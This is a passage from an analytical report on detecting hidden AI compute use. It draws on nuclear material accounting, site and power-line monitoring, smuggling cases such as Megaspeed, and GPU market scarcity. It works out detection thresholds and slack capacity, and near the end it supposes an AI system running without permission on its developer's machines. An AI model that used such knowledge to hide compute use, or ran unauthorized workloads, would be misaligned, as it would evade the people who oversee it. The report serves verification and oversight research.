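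Growth takes away much of this advantage over eight quarters, because the standard deviation of the count grows about 27 percent a quarter if the total grows 2.6-fold a year. A fixed fleet equal to one standard deviation at the start would equal only half a standard deviation after three quarters. By then it would have added about 0.9 to the running sum on average, and after that the allowance would cancel its contribution. The hidden fleet has to grow with the market to keep adding to the sum.

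Systematic errors are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the relative error has a random part *r*, which is different every quarter, and a systematic part *b*, which is always the same. If the accountant averages the anomaly over *n* quarters, the smallest detectable footprint, as a share of the total, is:

3.29 × √(r²/n + b²)

Averaging over more quarters reduces random error but not systematic error. A 5 percent error might consist of 4 percent random and 3 percent systematic error, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. The smallest detectable footprint would then be 16 percent of the total after one quarter, 12 percent after four and 10 percent after sixteen, and it would never fall below 9.9 percent.

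Much of the error in AI chip counts is systematic. You et al. estimate a single total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for Amazon and spread it over the quarters of 2024 and 2025. If the true total was 3 million, the figures for those quarters are on average a sixth too low, and adding them up does not correct this. Uncertainty about how long chips take to install has a standard deviation of about 1.8 million H100e, which alone would keep the smallest detectable footprint near 6 million H100e.

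A cumulative-sum test cannot distinguish a constant error of one standard deviation from a constant hidden fleet of the same size. The accountant could reset the zero point so that the test ignores any surplus present at the start, but it would then also miss any fleet already there.

Resetting helps detect fleets that appear later. A constant percentage error drops out when the accountant looks only at changes in the anomaly's share of the total, so a new fleet would show up as a step. But the errors in chip counts also drift. If the whole industry sped up installation as much as CoreWeave did, millions of extra chips would come into use without anyone hiding anything.

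### The same formula in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades to check that nobody is removing plutonium from civilian plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a plant's books say should be there with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

According to the agency's safeguards glossary, some difference is normal at plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder, because every measurement has an error. Inspectors have to distinguish that error from a diversion of one "significant quantity". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process.

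In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT calculated the smallest loss of plutonium that accounting could reliably detect at a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Lyman (2005) describes the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller considered the Japanese plant at Rokkasho, designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, and assumed a 1 percent measurement error and one full inventory a year. He used the IAEA's formula, which is the one derived above (3.29 × relative error × throughput), with the same 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms. The smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

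A measured shortfall of about 123 kilograms would trigger an alarm, and a true loss of 246 kilograms would trigger it 95 percent of the time. Lyman describes the 246 kilograms less exactly, as the amount that must be missing before inspectors can be 95 percent sure of a diversion.

The IAEA had wanted to detect 8 kilograms, about 0.1 percent of a year's throughput at such a plant. It adopted a looser goal based on what accounting could achieve, then apparently dropped that goal in 1991. Lyman suggests embarrassment could have been one reason. The agency's 2022 glossary still lists 1 percent as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing, a value that dates from the 1970s.

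A million AI copies with medium inputs would need about 50,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of a 20-million total. That share is larger than Miller's 0.1 percent, but the error is larger too. With a 10 percent error, the smallest detectable footprint is about 130 times the million-copy deployment, while the smallest detectable amount at Rokkasho is about 30 times the significant quantity. Flagging 100,000 H100e would require an error of 0.15 percent, which is lower than the 0.2 percent the agency expects at uranium enrichment plants, the most precise plants on its list.

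Miller also showed that weekly inventories would lower the limit enough to detect the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. At one percent of a week's throughput, the formula gives a limit of 4.7 kilograms. But an inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time for production.

The equivalent for AI chips would be to test each quarter's sales separately. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a quarter's sales are about a fifth of all the chips ever sold, so the smallest detectable footprint would also fall to about a fifth. The test would work only against somebody who acquired the chips all at once. CNIC's *Data*, a page of statistics from a Japanese campaign group, similarly points out that yearly plutonium shortfalls below 8 kilograms can add up to more than 8 kilograms over several years.

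The page also gives a nuclear example of how the detection limit grows with scale. The Tokai reprocessing plant separated 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, while the tests planned for Rokkasho would separate about 3.5 tonnes. At a 1 percent error, the smallest detectable loss would be 8.5 kilograms at Tokai and 115 kilograms in the Rokkasho tests.

### The Tokai shortfall

In January 2003, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003), the Japanese government announced that the Tokai plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since it opened. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities. The government denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium from the plant.

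Two months later it reduced the figure to 59 kilograms and blamed a computational error, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports. According to Lyman, officials now said that 106 of the other 147 kilograms were in liquid waste, 12 were in the fuel's metal cladding, and 29 had decayed into americium. He doubts that anyone could have measured these amounts so precisely. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

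Whether 59 kilograms is suspicious depends on whether the plant's errors were systematic or independent from year to year. By 2003 it had extracted 6.9 tonnes, so the expected total was about 7.1 tonnes. If the 1 percent error was systematic, its standard deviation over the plant's life was 71 kilograms and the alarm level was 117 kilograms, so the original figure of 206 would have triggered an alarm but the revised one wouldn't. If the errors were independent, they mostly cancelled out over about 25 years of operation. The standard deviation was then 14 kilograms, and even 59 kilograms would be far above the alarm level of 23.

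The 206-kilogram discrepancy at Tokai was the difference between the amount of plutonium the fuel was calculated to contain and the amount measured on arrival. AI accounting makes the same kind of comparison when it checks a forecast against a count. Officials resolved much of the Tokai discrepancy by correcting the expected value, without finding any more plutonium.

Accounting has found a real loss, though slowly. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked for months, spilling liquid that contained about 190 kilograms of dissolved plutonium on the plant's premises. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the staff who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to notice a problem, about eight months after the leak began. They needed another month to be sure.

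### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors have far better access than someone accounting for AI compute from outside. They read the plant's books, take samples and watch the operator measure its stock. Lyman cites members of the Rokkasho safeguards design team, who considered open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important reason for the safeguards' success. Miller's 246 kilograms is what inspectors could achieve with that access, so accounting from outside probably can't do better than the nuclear record.

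Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in another respect. The IAEA distinguishes material in bulk from separate items, such as fuel assemblies, that inspectors can identify one by one. For items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result requires investigation. Chips are items, and the errors in today's counts come from guesses about prices, product mixes and delivery times. An inspector with the makers' and owners' records could in principle remove most of these errors. At a reprocessing plant, better records would not remove the error in measuring a tank of liquid.

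The IAEA also has an agreed figure for how much plutonium is enough to matter. There is no such figure for chips, and any figure would have to change as chips and models improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

Nuclear inspectors look for missing plutonium because it has to leave the plant before anyone can build a bomb with it, but a chip can run a secret workload while it stays in its declared rack and appears in every inventory.

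## Using smaller accounts: countries, companies, sites and power lines

Nuclear inspectors account for material separately at each plant. AI chips can likewise be counted separately for each country, company, data center or power line. If the relative error stays the same, a smaller account has a smaller error in chips, which makes it possible to detect hidden use of fewer chips.

Suppose an accountant estimates the compute at a campus of 100,000 H100e with a standard deviation of 5 percent, or 5,000 H100e. Using the formula from the previous section, the smallest detectable footprint is 3.29 × 5,000, or about 16,000 H100e. With the same relative error on a world total of 20 million H100e, it is 3.3 million, or 200 times as much.

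| Account | Size (H100e) | Relative error | Smallest detectable footprint (H100e) | Copies it could run (25,000-token inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 5% (optimistic) | 3.3 million | 66 million |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 16% | 0.93 million | 19 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 7% | 0.15 million | 3 million |
| One campus | 100,000 | 5% (assumed) | 16,000 | 330,000 |

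A single campus would keep some of this advantage even if the errors in the world total mostly cancelled out. If the world's 20 million H100e sat in 200 such campuses, each with an independent error of 5,000, the total would have a standard deviation of 5,000 × √200, or about 71,000. The smallest detectable footprint would then be about 230,000 H100e, 14 times the figure for one campus.

The total is better for detecting a fleet that is spread thinly. If the same 230,000 H100e were divided evenly among the 200 campuses, each would have about 1,200 extra, a quarter of the standard deviation for one campus. That excess would be unlikely to stand out in any campus account, but it would stand out in the total as long as the errors were independent.

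The baseline for a site is also steadier. Legitimate compute at a data center mostly grows in steps, when a new hall opens or the operator replaces old chips, so accounting for a finished campus doesn't require a forecast of worldwide demand. In Epoch AI's series of site sizes, Colossus 1 stayed at about 280,000 H100e from November 2025 to May 2026, while the world's stock grew by about 8 percent a month.

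A campus of 100,000 H100e is no longer unusual. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* puts a Virginia campus at 88,000 H100e, 82 megawatts and $3.1 billion. In September 2024, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's series, with 100,000 H100e.

The 5 percent error is optimistic for an outsider's estimate. You et al. expected a million Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI later estimated 700,000. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 1 fell from 280,000 H100e in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returned to 280,000 in November. Either chips moved out and others moved in, or the estimate changed. In both cases, the difference was more than four times the footprint one could flag in the worked example.

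### The cost of many accounts

Checking many accounts produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, so an accountant who watched all of them might have about 1,000 accounts. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, there would be about 50 false alarms every quarter. If one site did hide a fleet, the accountant would have about 51 alarms to investigate, and only one would be real.

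To cut this to one false alarm a quarter, the accountant has to lower the false alarm rate for each account to 0.1 percent. This raises the alarm level from 1.645 to 3.09 standard deviations, and the smallest detectable footprint from 3.29 to about 4.7 (3.09 + 1.645). For the campus, the smallest detectable footprint rises from 16,000 to about 24,000 H100e. Allowing only one false alarm in ten years, or 40,000 tests, would raise it to 5.7 standard deviations, or about 28,000 H100e.

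Making false alarms 2,000 times rarer raises the detectable footprint by less than three quarters if errors follow a bell curve, in which large errors almost never happen. But an accountant who assumed a 5 percent error would have called the New Carlisle shortfall a six-standard-deviation event, with odds of about one in a billion. False alarms would therefore be more frequent in practice than the formula predicts. An accountant would do better to set the alarm level from the errors in past estimates, using sites whose operators later disclosed their size.

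Having many accounts does help with systematic errors. If the accountant misjudges how much power a server uses, hundreds of sites will look too large at once, while a hidden fleet at one site raises only that site's anomaly. The accountant can subtract the average anomaly from every account and look for sites that still stand out. This would also remove any hidden use common to the whole industry.

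Accounting for individual sites also requires data on them. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. That is far more than the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, but the database still leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute.

### Finding sites from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find candidate sites through news, satellite images and earlier research. They then study the images along with permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate power, compute and cost. Small details in the images can show whether a site is running. At the Chester campus, Epoch AI judged that Building 2 was operational because it saw colored streaks on the cooling towers, a sign of moving fans.

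This process favors large sites. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. The campus in the worked example is roughly that size.

Searching images automatically could find sites that nobody has written about. The main evidence on how well this works is Joshua Clymer's classifier, described earlier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Clymer had labeled the smallest of the four as a small university cluster.

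Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that caught half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of 10,000 H100e on this analysis. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest facility that could be found. More effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller ones.

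Detection is likely to get harder below about 10 megawatts, though, because of how sites are cooled. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller sites can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100e needs large towers but fits into about 2,000 square meters, which would make it unusual. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

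Even at 3 percent, 30,000 of every million small buildings would have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data center's towers are tall and stand on the ground, unlike the smaller rooftop units on some commercial buildings, so an analyst could rule out many of the 30,000. But a classifier that wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand would still produce 1,000 false leads per million.

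*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask, so infrared images could reveal a facility that ordinary images don't. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims a resolution of 3.5 meters by day and night. Thermal images could also help show whether a known site is busy or idle.

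Images don't show what a site's chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a campus in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, but lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. The campus is large enough to run about 4 million copies with medium inputs, and public evidence doesn't establish which part of Google uses it.

### Reading the power lines

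Electricity records can show that a building uses an unusually large amount of power even if it looks ordinary in images. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data center's computation from the energy delivered to it. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

Converting power to H100e is a problem even at sites that analysts know well. Epoch AI's figures work out to 0.93 kilowatts of computing power draw per H100e at the Chester campus and 1.19 at Omaha. The ratios differ because the two sites have different chips. An accountant who measured 100 megawatts at an unfamiliar campus would get 107,000 H100e with the Chester ratio and 84,000 with the Omaha ratio. The difference of 23,000 is larger than the 16,000 H100e detectable in the worked example, so keeping the error to 5 percent requires knowing which chips the campus has.

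The ratio of compute to power also changes when an operator upgrades. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Omaha will have 4.5 times as much compute on 1.7 times as much power. Anyone who estimated compute from power using the old ratio would miss most of the growth.

Without a known site to start from, the accountant has to pick out AI loads among all the others. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings don't have that pattern, but many other customers do.

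| Size of site | Continuous load | Ordinary customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operation, of which the United States has millions |

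Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers, since they too are buildings full of chips that run day and night. The American mines that the Energy Information Administration identified can together draw about as much power as all the world's AI chips did in January 2026, and some reach 500 megawatts. An accountant looking at load alone could not tell a mine of that size from an AI data center with hundreds of thousands of H100e.

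The records also belong to the power companies, so an accountant needs their cooperation, which a state with something to hide can block. Sites that generate their own power may not appear in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat power monitoring as a complement to images. The two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so a building that looks like a warehouse in images might still stand out in the power records.

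### Miners who don't pay for their power

Power companies face a similar problem of hidden use when cryptocurrency miners steal electricity. A company can subtract the energy it billed to customers on a line from the energy it sent down the line. Engineers can estimate how much of the difference was lost as heat in wires and transformers, and the rest is unexplained.

The arithmetic is the same as for chips. Suppose a line carries 10 megawatts and engineers know its normal losses to within 100 kilowatts, or 1 percent of the load. The smallest theft the company could reliably flag is about 330 kilowatts, roughly the power that 330 H100e would use. For a national grid carrying 20,000 megawatts with the same relative error, the threshold is about 660 megawatts. A national total could show that theft had become a large problem, but an inspector could use a mismatch on one line to find the right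 street.

This works because the miner doesn't pay for the electricity. An AI operator who does pay creates no unexplained loss on the line, however secret the work, and looks to the power company like an ordinary large customer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare a customer's power use with the business it claims to run, but this brings back the problem of look-alike loads.

### How many chips reached China

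Smuggling cases are the best-documented examples of outsiders detecting missing AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's compute.

Epoch AI reached this result by making two estimates of the same quantity. Each is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and records the range of answers.

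The diversion estimate starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The simulation then discounts the cases, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scales the result up, because many smugglers are never caught.

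A hand calculation illustrates the method. Counting three quarters of the chips in the Super Micro case, half of those in the next largest case and all of those in the other cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80 percent, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reporting, leaves about 150,000. If these cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

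The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and the evidence for that is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its 90 percent range for the share is 10 to 80 percent in one passage and 10 to 60 percent in another. In the hand calculation, a share of 10 percent would mean 1.5 million H100e, 60 percent about 250,000, and 80 percent about 190,000.

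Epoch AI bases its resale estimate on sellers inside China, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then allows for buyers who arrange their own imports, since reporters are less likely to hear about them. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

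Epoch AI averages random draws from the two simulations, which narrows the interval. This narrowing would be fully justified if the two estimates were independent, but they share some evidence, and Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both. The true range may therefore be wider. Other published estimates don't resolve this uncertainty either. Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the same think tank's figures to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100e.

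None of these estimates comes from subtracting known compute from a total. A world account would need a relative error of about 1 percent to flag 660,000 H100e reliably, and even then the chips wouldn't appear in the residual if the accountant had assigned them to a buyer in another country. An account of China alone could flag them reliably with an error of 11 percent, because China's total would be only about 1.8 million H100e, including about 1.1 million from legal imports and domestic production. But the accountant would have to count the chips running inside China, because sales records list the smuggled ones elsewhere.

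Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg found operators in western China building dozens of data centers with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. That figure reflects how many processors the builders expected to obtain rather than how many they had.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The second-largest case on Epoch AI's list is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000, about 111,000 H100e, as possibly diverted.

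Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. If both counts had independent errors of 5 percent, the standard deviation of their difference would be about 8,000 GPUs. The gap would then be about six standard deviations, which would exceed even the stricter alarm level for 1,000 accounts. The same chips would be about half a percent of a world total of 20 million H100e.

The gap could still have an innocent cause. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's report, the import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, most of which had arrived over six months earlier, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them when they visited the data centers. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but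 declined to say whether the chips in storage made up the difference. Six months is the long end of Epoch AI's range for the time between sale and installation, so unusually slow installation could explain some of the gap.

UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that in December 2025 Megaspeed said there was no evidence of illegal transfers, and that Nvidia said its own review had found no diversion.

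Investigators had become suspicious well before Bloomberg published its count. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* describes a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* quotes the departments as crediting "proactive monitoring", a term that could cover anything from trade data to a tip.

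After the inspection, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large deliveries of Nvidia chips for eight more months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

In November 2026, Bloomberg found restricted chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang and Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. Reporters entered it into a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer and a matching model. It is unclear how the rack got to Shanghai, so the find doesn't show where Megaspeed's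 50,000 GPUs went. Still, the loan filings led reporters to 72 chips, about 180 H100e, which is far too few for a count to detect.

### How the smuggling came to light

Other cases show a similar mixture of evidence. The table lists the evidence that officials or journalists have made public, which isn't always what first made investigators suspicious. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

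| Case | Alleged scale | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | Customs records that exceed the chips found at its sites |
| Super Micro employees and a Thai buyer | $2.5 billion of servers | A buyer without the data center space for its purchases |
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars | A customer that didn't exist at its listed address, and payments from China |
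| Earthmade, California | $300 million of servers | Bank records, emails and a packing list |
| Chinese resellers, 2025 | $1 billion in three months | Sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge |

The ALX case was based partly on one delivery. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese nationals arrested in US for illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* (2025) reports that ALX declared a customer in Singapore on a $28 million invoice, but an American export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China had paid ALX, but the freight companies that received the shipments had not.

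Most of the evidence in the Earthmade case came from insiders' own messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, and prosecutors say a co-conspirator then told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. Journalists investigating the resellers also relied on what people disclosed. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* describes sellers who advertised openly on social media, which they could do because trading the chips inside China is legal.

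Regional totals did make people suspicious. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that he had never received a straight answer on how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China. But a regional surplus doesn't show which company is involved, and the number of legitimate data centers in the region was also growing quickly.

The Thai case shows how a smaller account can reveal purchases that are hard to see in a global one. OBON, a Bangkok company, bought servers that Epoch AI estimates at about 141,000 H100e, well under 1 percent of the world's stock. Officials say the servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data center space. That was more than OBON's entire capacity and a large share of the few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in Thailand.

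Nvidia disputes that this should have raised an alarm. A spokesperson said a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. A company that plans to build data centers may well buy servers before it has room for them, so someone has to look for the servers to tell whether the mismatch points to a smuggler or an ambitious customer. Prosecutors allege that the people who checked in this case found dummies with genuine Nvidia stickers on them.

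## Whether scarce capacity would expose hidden use

All of these accounts depend on an estimate of how many chips legitimate work requires. One argument for detection seems to need no such estimate. The world has a fixed number of running AI chips at any moment. If customers already want more than those chips can serve, every chip that a hidden deployment uses is one somebody else would have paid for. The loss must then appear as a refused customer, a higher price or missing revenue.

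On this view, hidden use becomes harder to conceal if demand grows faster than supply, because no idle chips are left to take and each chip is worth more to whoever loses it. A million copies with 25,000-token inputs would need about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs. The investor Tunguz put the short-term rental price of a Blackwell B200 at $4.95 an hour in April 2026. At that price, the copies would displace about $870 million of business a year.

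The argument fails if the market has enough slack to absorb the hidden use, or if nobody can trace a shortage to its cause.

### How tight the market is

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared growth in demand for tokens with growth in chips' capacity to serve them. Google's token count was growing around tenfold a year, as was an estimate for all providers from the newsletter Exponential View. Capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple every year.

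The gap is probably smaller than that. Google's published totals grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and Li's later index shows 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity. Epoch AI also warns that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing the tokens are, and a shift to smaller models raises the token count without using more chips.

The comparison is also of growth rates, and the absolute levels of demand and capacity don't show a shortage. Exponential View's estimate comes to about 5 billion tokens a second worldwide. In Epoch AI's model, the Blackwell chips of 2025 could generate 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000-token inputs, enough to handle that traffic even if every token were output. If 25 of every 26 tokens were input, the traffic would have occupied about 3 percent of the chips. Larger models, longer inputs, research and training must take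 up much of the rest, but outsiders can't tell how much is idle.

The rental market gives better evidence of a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long contract, had sold out for every type of GPU by March 2026. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 older Nvidia GPUs, half had none left. Customers had also booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

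The shortage lasted into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Andreessen Horowitz figures for price rises since January. In Ko's *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*, an executive at the cloud company Nebius predicts it will sell all of its 2027 capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November, still describes demand as exceeding supply. Sellers and investors benefit from talk of scarcity, but buyers did pay the higher prices.

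ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reports that at the end of November one large seller, SpaceX, lowered its short-term offers for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 75 providers' publicly posted prices and shows a much smaller rise for older chips than the transaction data do.

| What the price covers | Period | Change | Source |
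|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, short-term | Six weeks from early March 2026 | +114% | Tunguz |
| H200 | January to October 2026 | +160% | Asianet Newsable |
| B200 | January to October 2026 | +120% | Asianet Newsable |
| H100 | January to October 2026 | +35% | Asianet Newsable |
| Newest chips, posted | October 2024 to November 2026 | +157% | Sarı |
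| Chips from 2020 to 2023, posted | October 2024 to November 2026 | +19% | Sarı |
| Blackwell, SpaceX's offers | November 2026 | −20% to −35% | ITHome |

### How much slack remains

A sold-out rental market shows that customers hold contracts for the chips, but the chips may still sit idle. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand machines were refusing to give them back, and that some were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. People hoard capacity like this when they fear they won't be able to rent it again, and those who sublet evidently had more than they needed.

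The figures below are rough estimates for mid-2026. They assume that 23 million H100e are running, the midpoint of the earlier range, and that half of them serve users, as at OpenAI in 2025. Applying OpenAI's split to the whole world is a guess.

| Source of slack | Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold but not yet running | Installation takes one to two quarters | 7–13 million |
| Serving chips idle outside busy hours | Average load is 75 to 90 percent of peak | 1.2–2.9 million |
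| Chips that better software frees | Each serving chip produces 10 percent more | 1.0 million |

Chips awaiting installation aren't serving anybody, so using them secretly would turn no current customer away. It would delay capacity for their buyers, but such delays already happen. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft spent $4.8 billion less than it had forecast in the quarter to September 2026, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity by other companies. If half of that was for B300s at their 2025 price, the shortfall is about 140,000 H100e, nearly three times what the million copies need.

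The evidence for slack outside busy hours is indirect. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak times and offered them incentives to work at other times, which would make little sense if its chips were equally busy around the clock. But the range of loads in the table is an assumption, and operators can fill quiet hours with training or other work that can wait, so the true slack may be well below 1.2 million.

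Software gains are harder to see from outside because they leave the number of chips unchanged. Speculative decoding, the draft-model technique described earlier, raises throughput by 1.6 to 2 times, although Epoch AI thinks most major providers already use it. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100e to serve users at the end of 2025, a 10 percent gain in throughput would have freed about 80,000 H100e. In a tight market OpenAI would want to sell that capacity, but an outsider who didn't know about the gain couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done so.

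Excluding chips that aren't running yet, the slack totals 2 to 4 million H100e. That is enough for 10 million copies with medium inputs (500,000 H100e) or 1 million with long inputs (600,000), but not for 10 million with long inputs (6 million). Even if the slack estimate is ten times too high, 1 million copies with medium inputs would fit. No single user could reach all of this slack, because most of it is in fleets that only their operators control. An operator's own secret project, or an AI system running without permission on its developer's machines, could use only the slack in that one fleet.

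### What a price rise can show

Suppose that the hidden use does displace paying customers. The effect on price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers reduce their use when the price rises by 1 percent. For small changes, with each term on the right as a percentage of running chips:

price rise ≈ (unexpected demand − unexpected supply + hidden use) ÷ elasticity

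SemiAnalysis considers demand relatively inelastic for now, because customers gain far more from AI tools than the tools cost. A million copies with medium inputs would use about 0.2 percent of the running chips. That would raise prices by 0.4 percent if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, or by 2 percent if it were 0.1.

A low elasticity therefore makes prices more sensitive to hidden use, but it magnifies surprises in legitimate demand or supply by the same factor, so it doesn't help the accountant tell the two apart. The smallest detectable footprint remains 3.29 times the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the combined error in forecasting demand and supply had a standard deviation of 5 percent of running chips, that footprint would be about 3.8 million H100e.

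So the argument from scarcity still needs a baseline. A price shows that demand exceeds supply, but the accountant has to know how much of that demand is legitimate. At tenfold growth a year, demand rises by about 0.6 percent a day, so the million copies add as much demand as eight hours of ordinary growth.

Several ordinary causes have moved prices by far more than 2 percent:

- Memory makers were charging roughly four to five times as much as a year earlier in early 2026. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, according to SemiAnalysis.
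- Tunguz finds that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in the B200's price.
- Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI, which were buying capacity aggressively, as the most likely causes of a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices by May 2026.

The price is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised price in the same week was $3.53, 29 percent above the transaction price. An accountant could avoid this gap by following only one of the two series, but posted prices can stay flat for months. On-demand providers usually fix a price and let the share of machines in use vary, so SemiAnalysis regards that share as the better indicator of short-term demand. Usually only the providers know that share.

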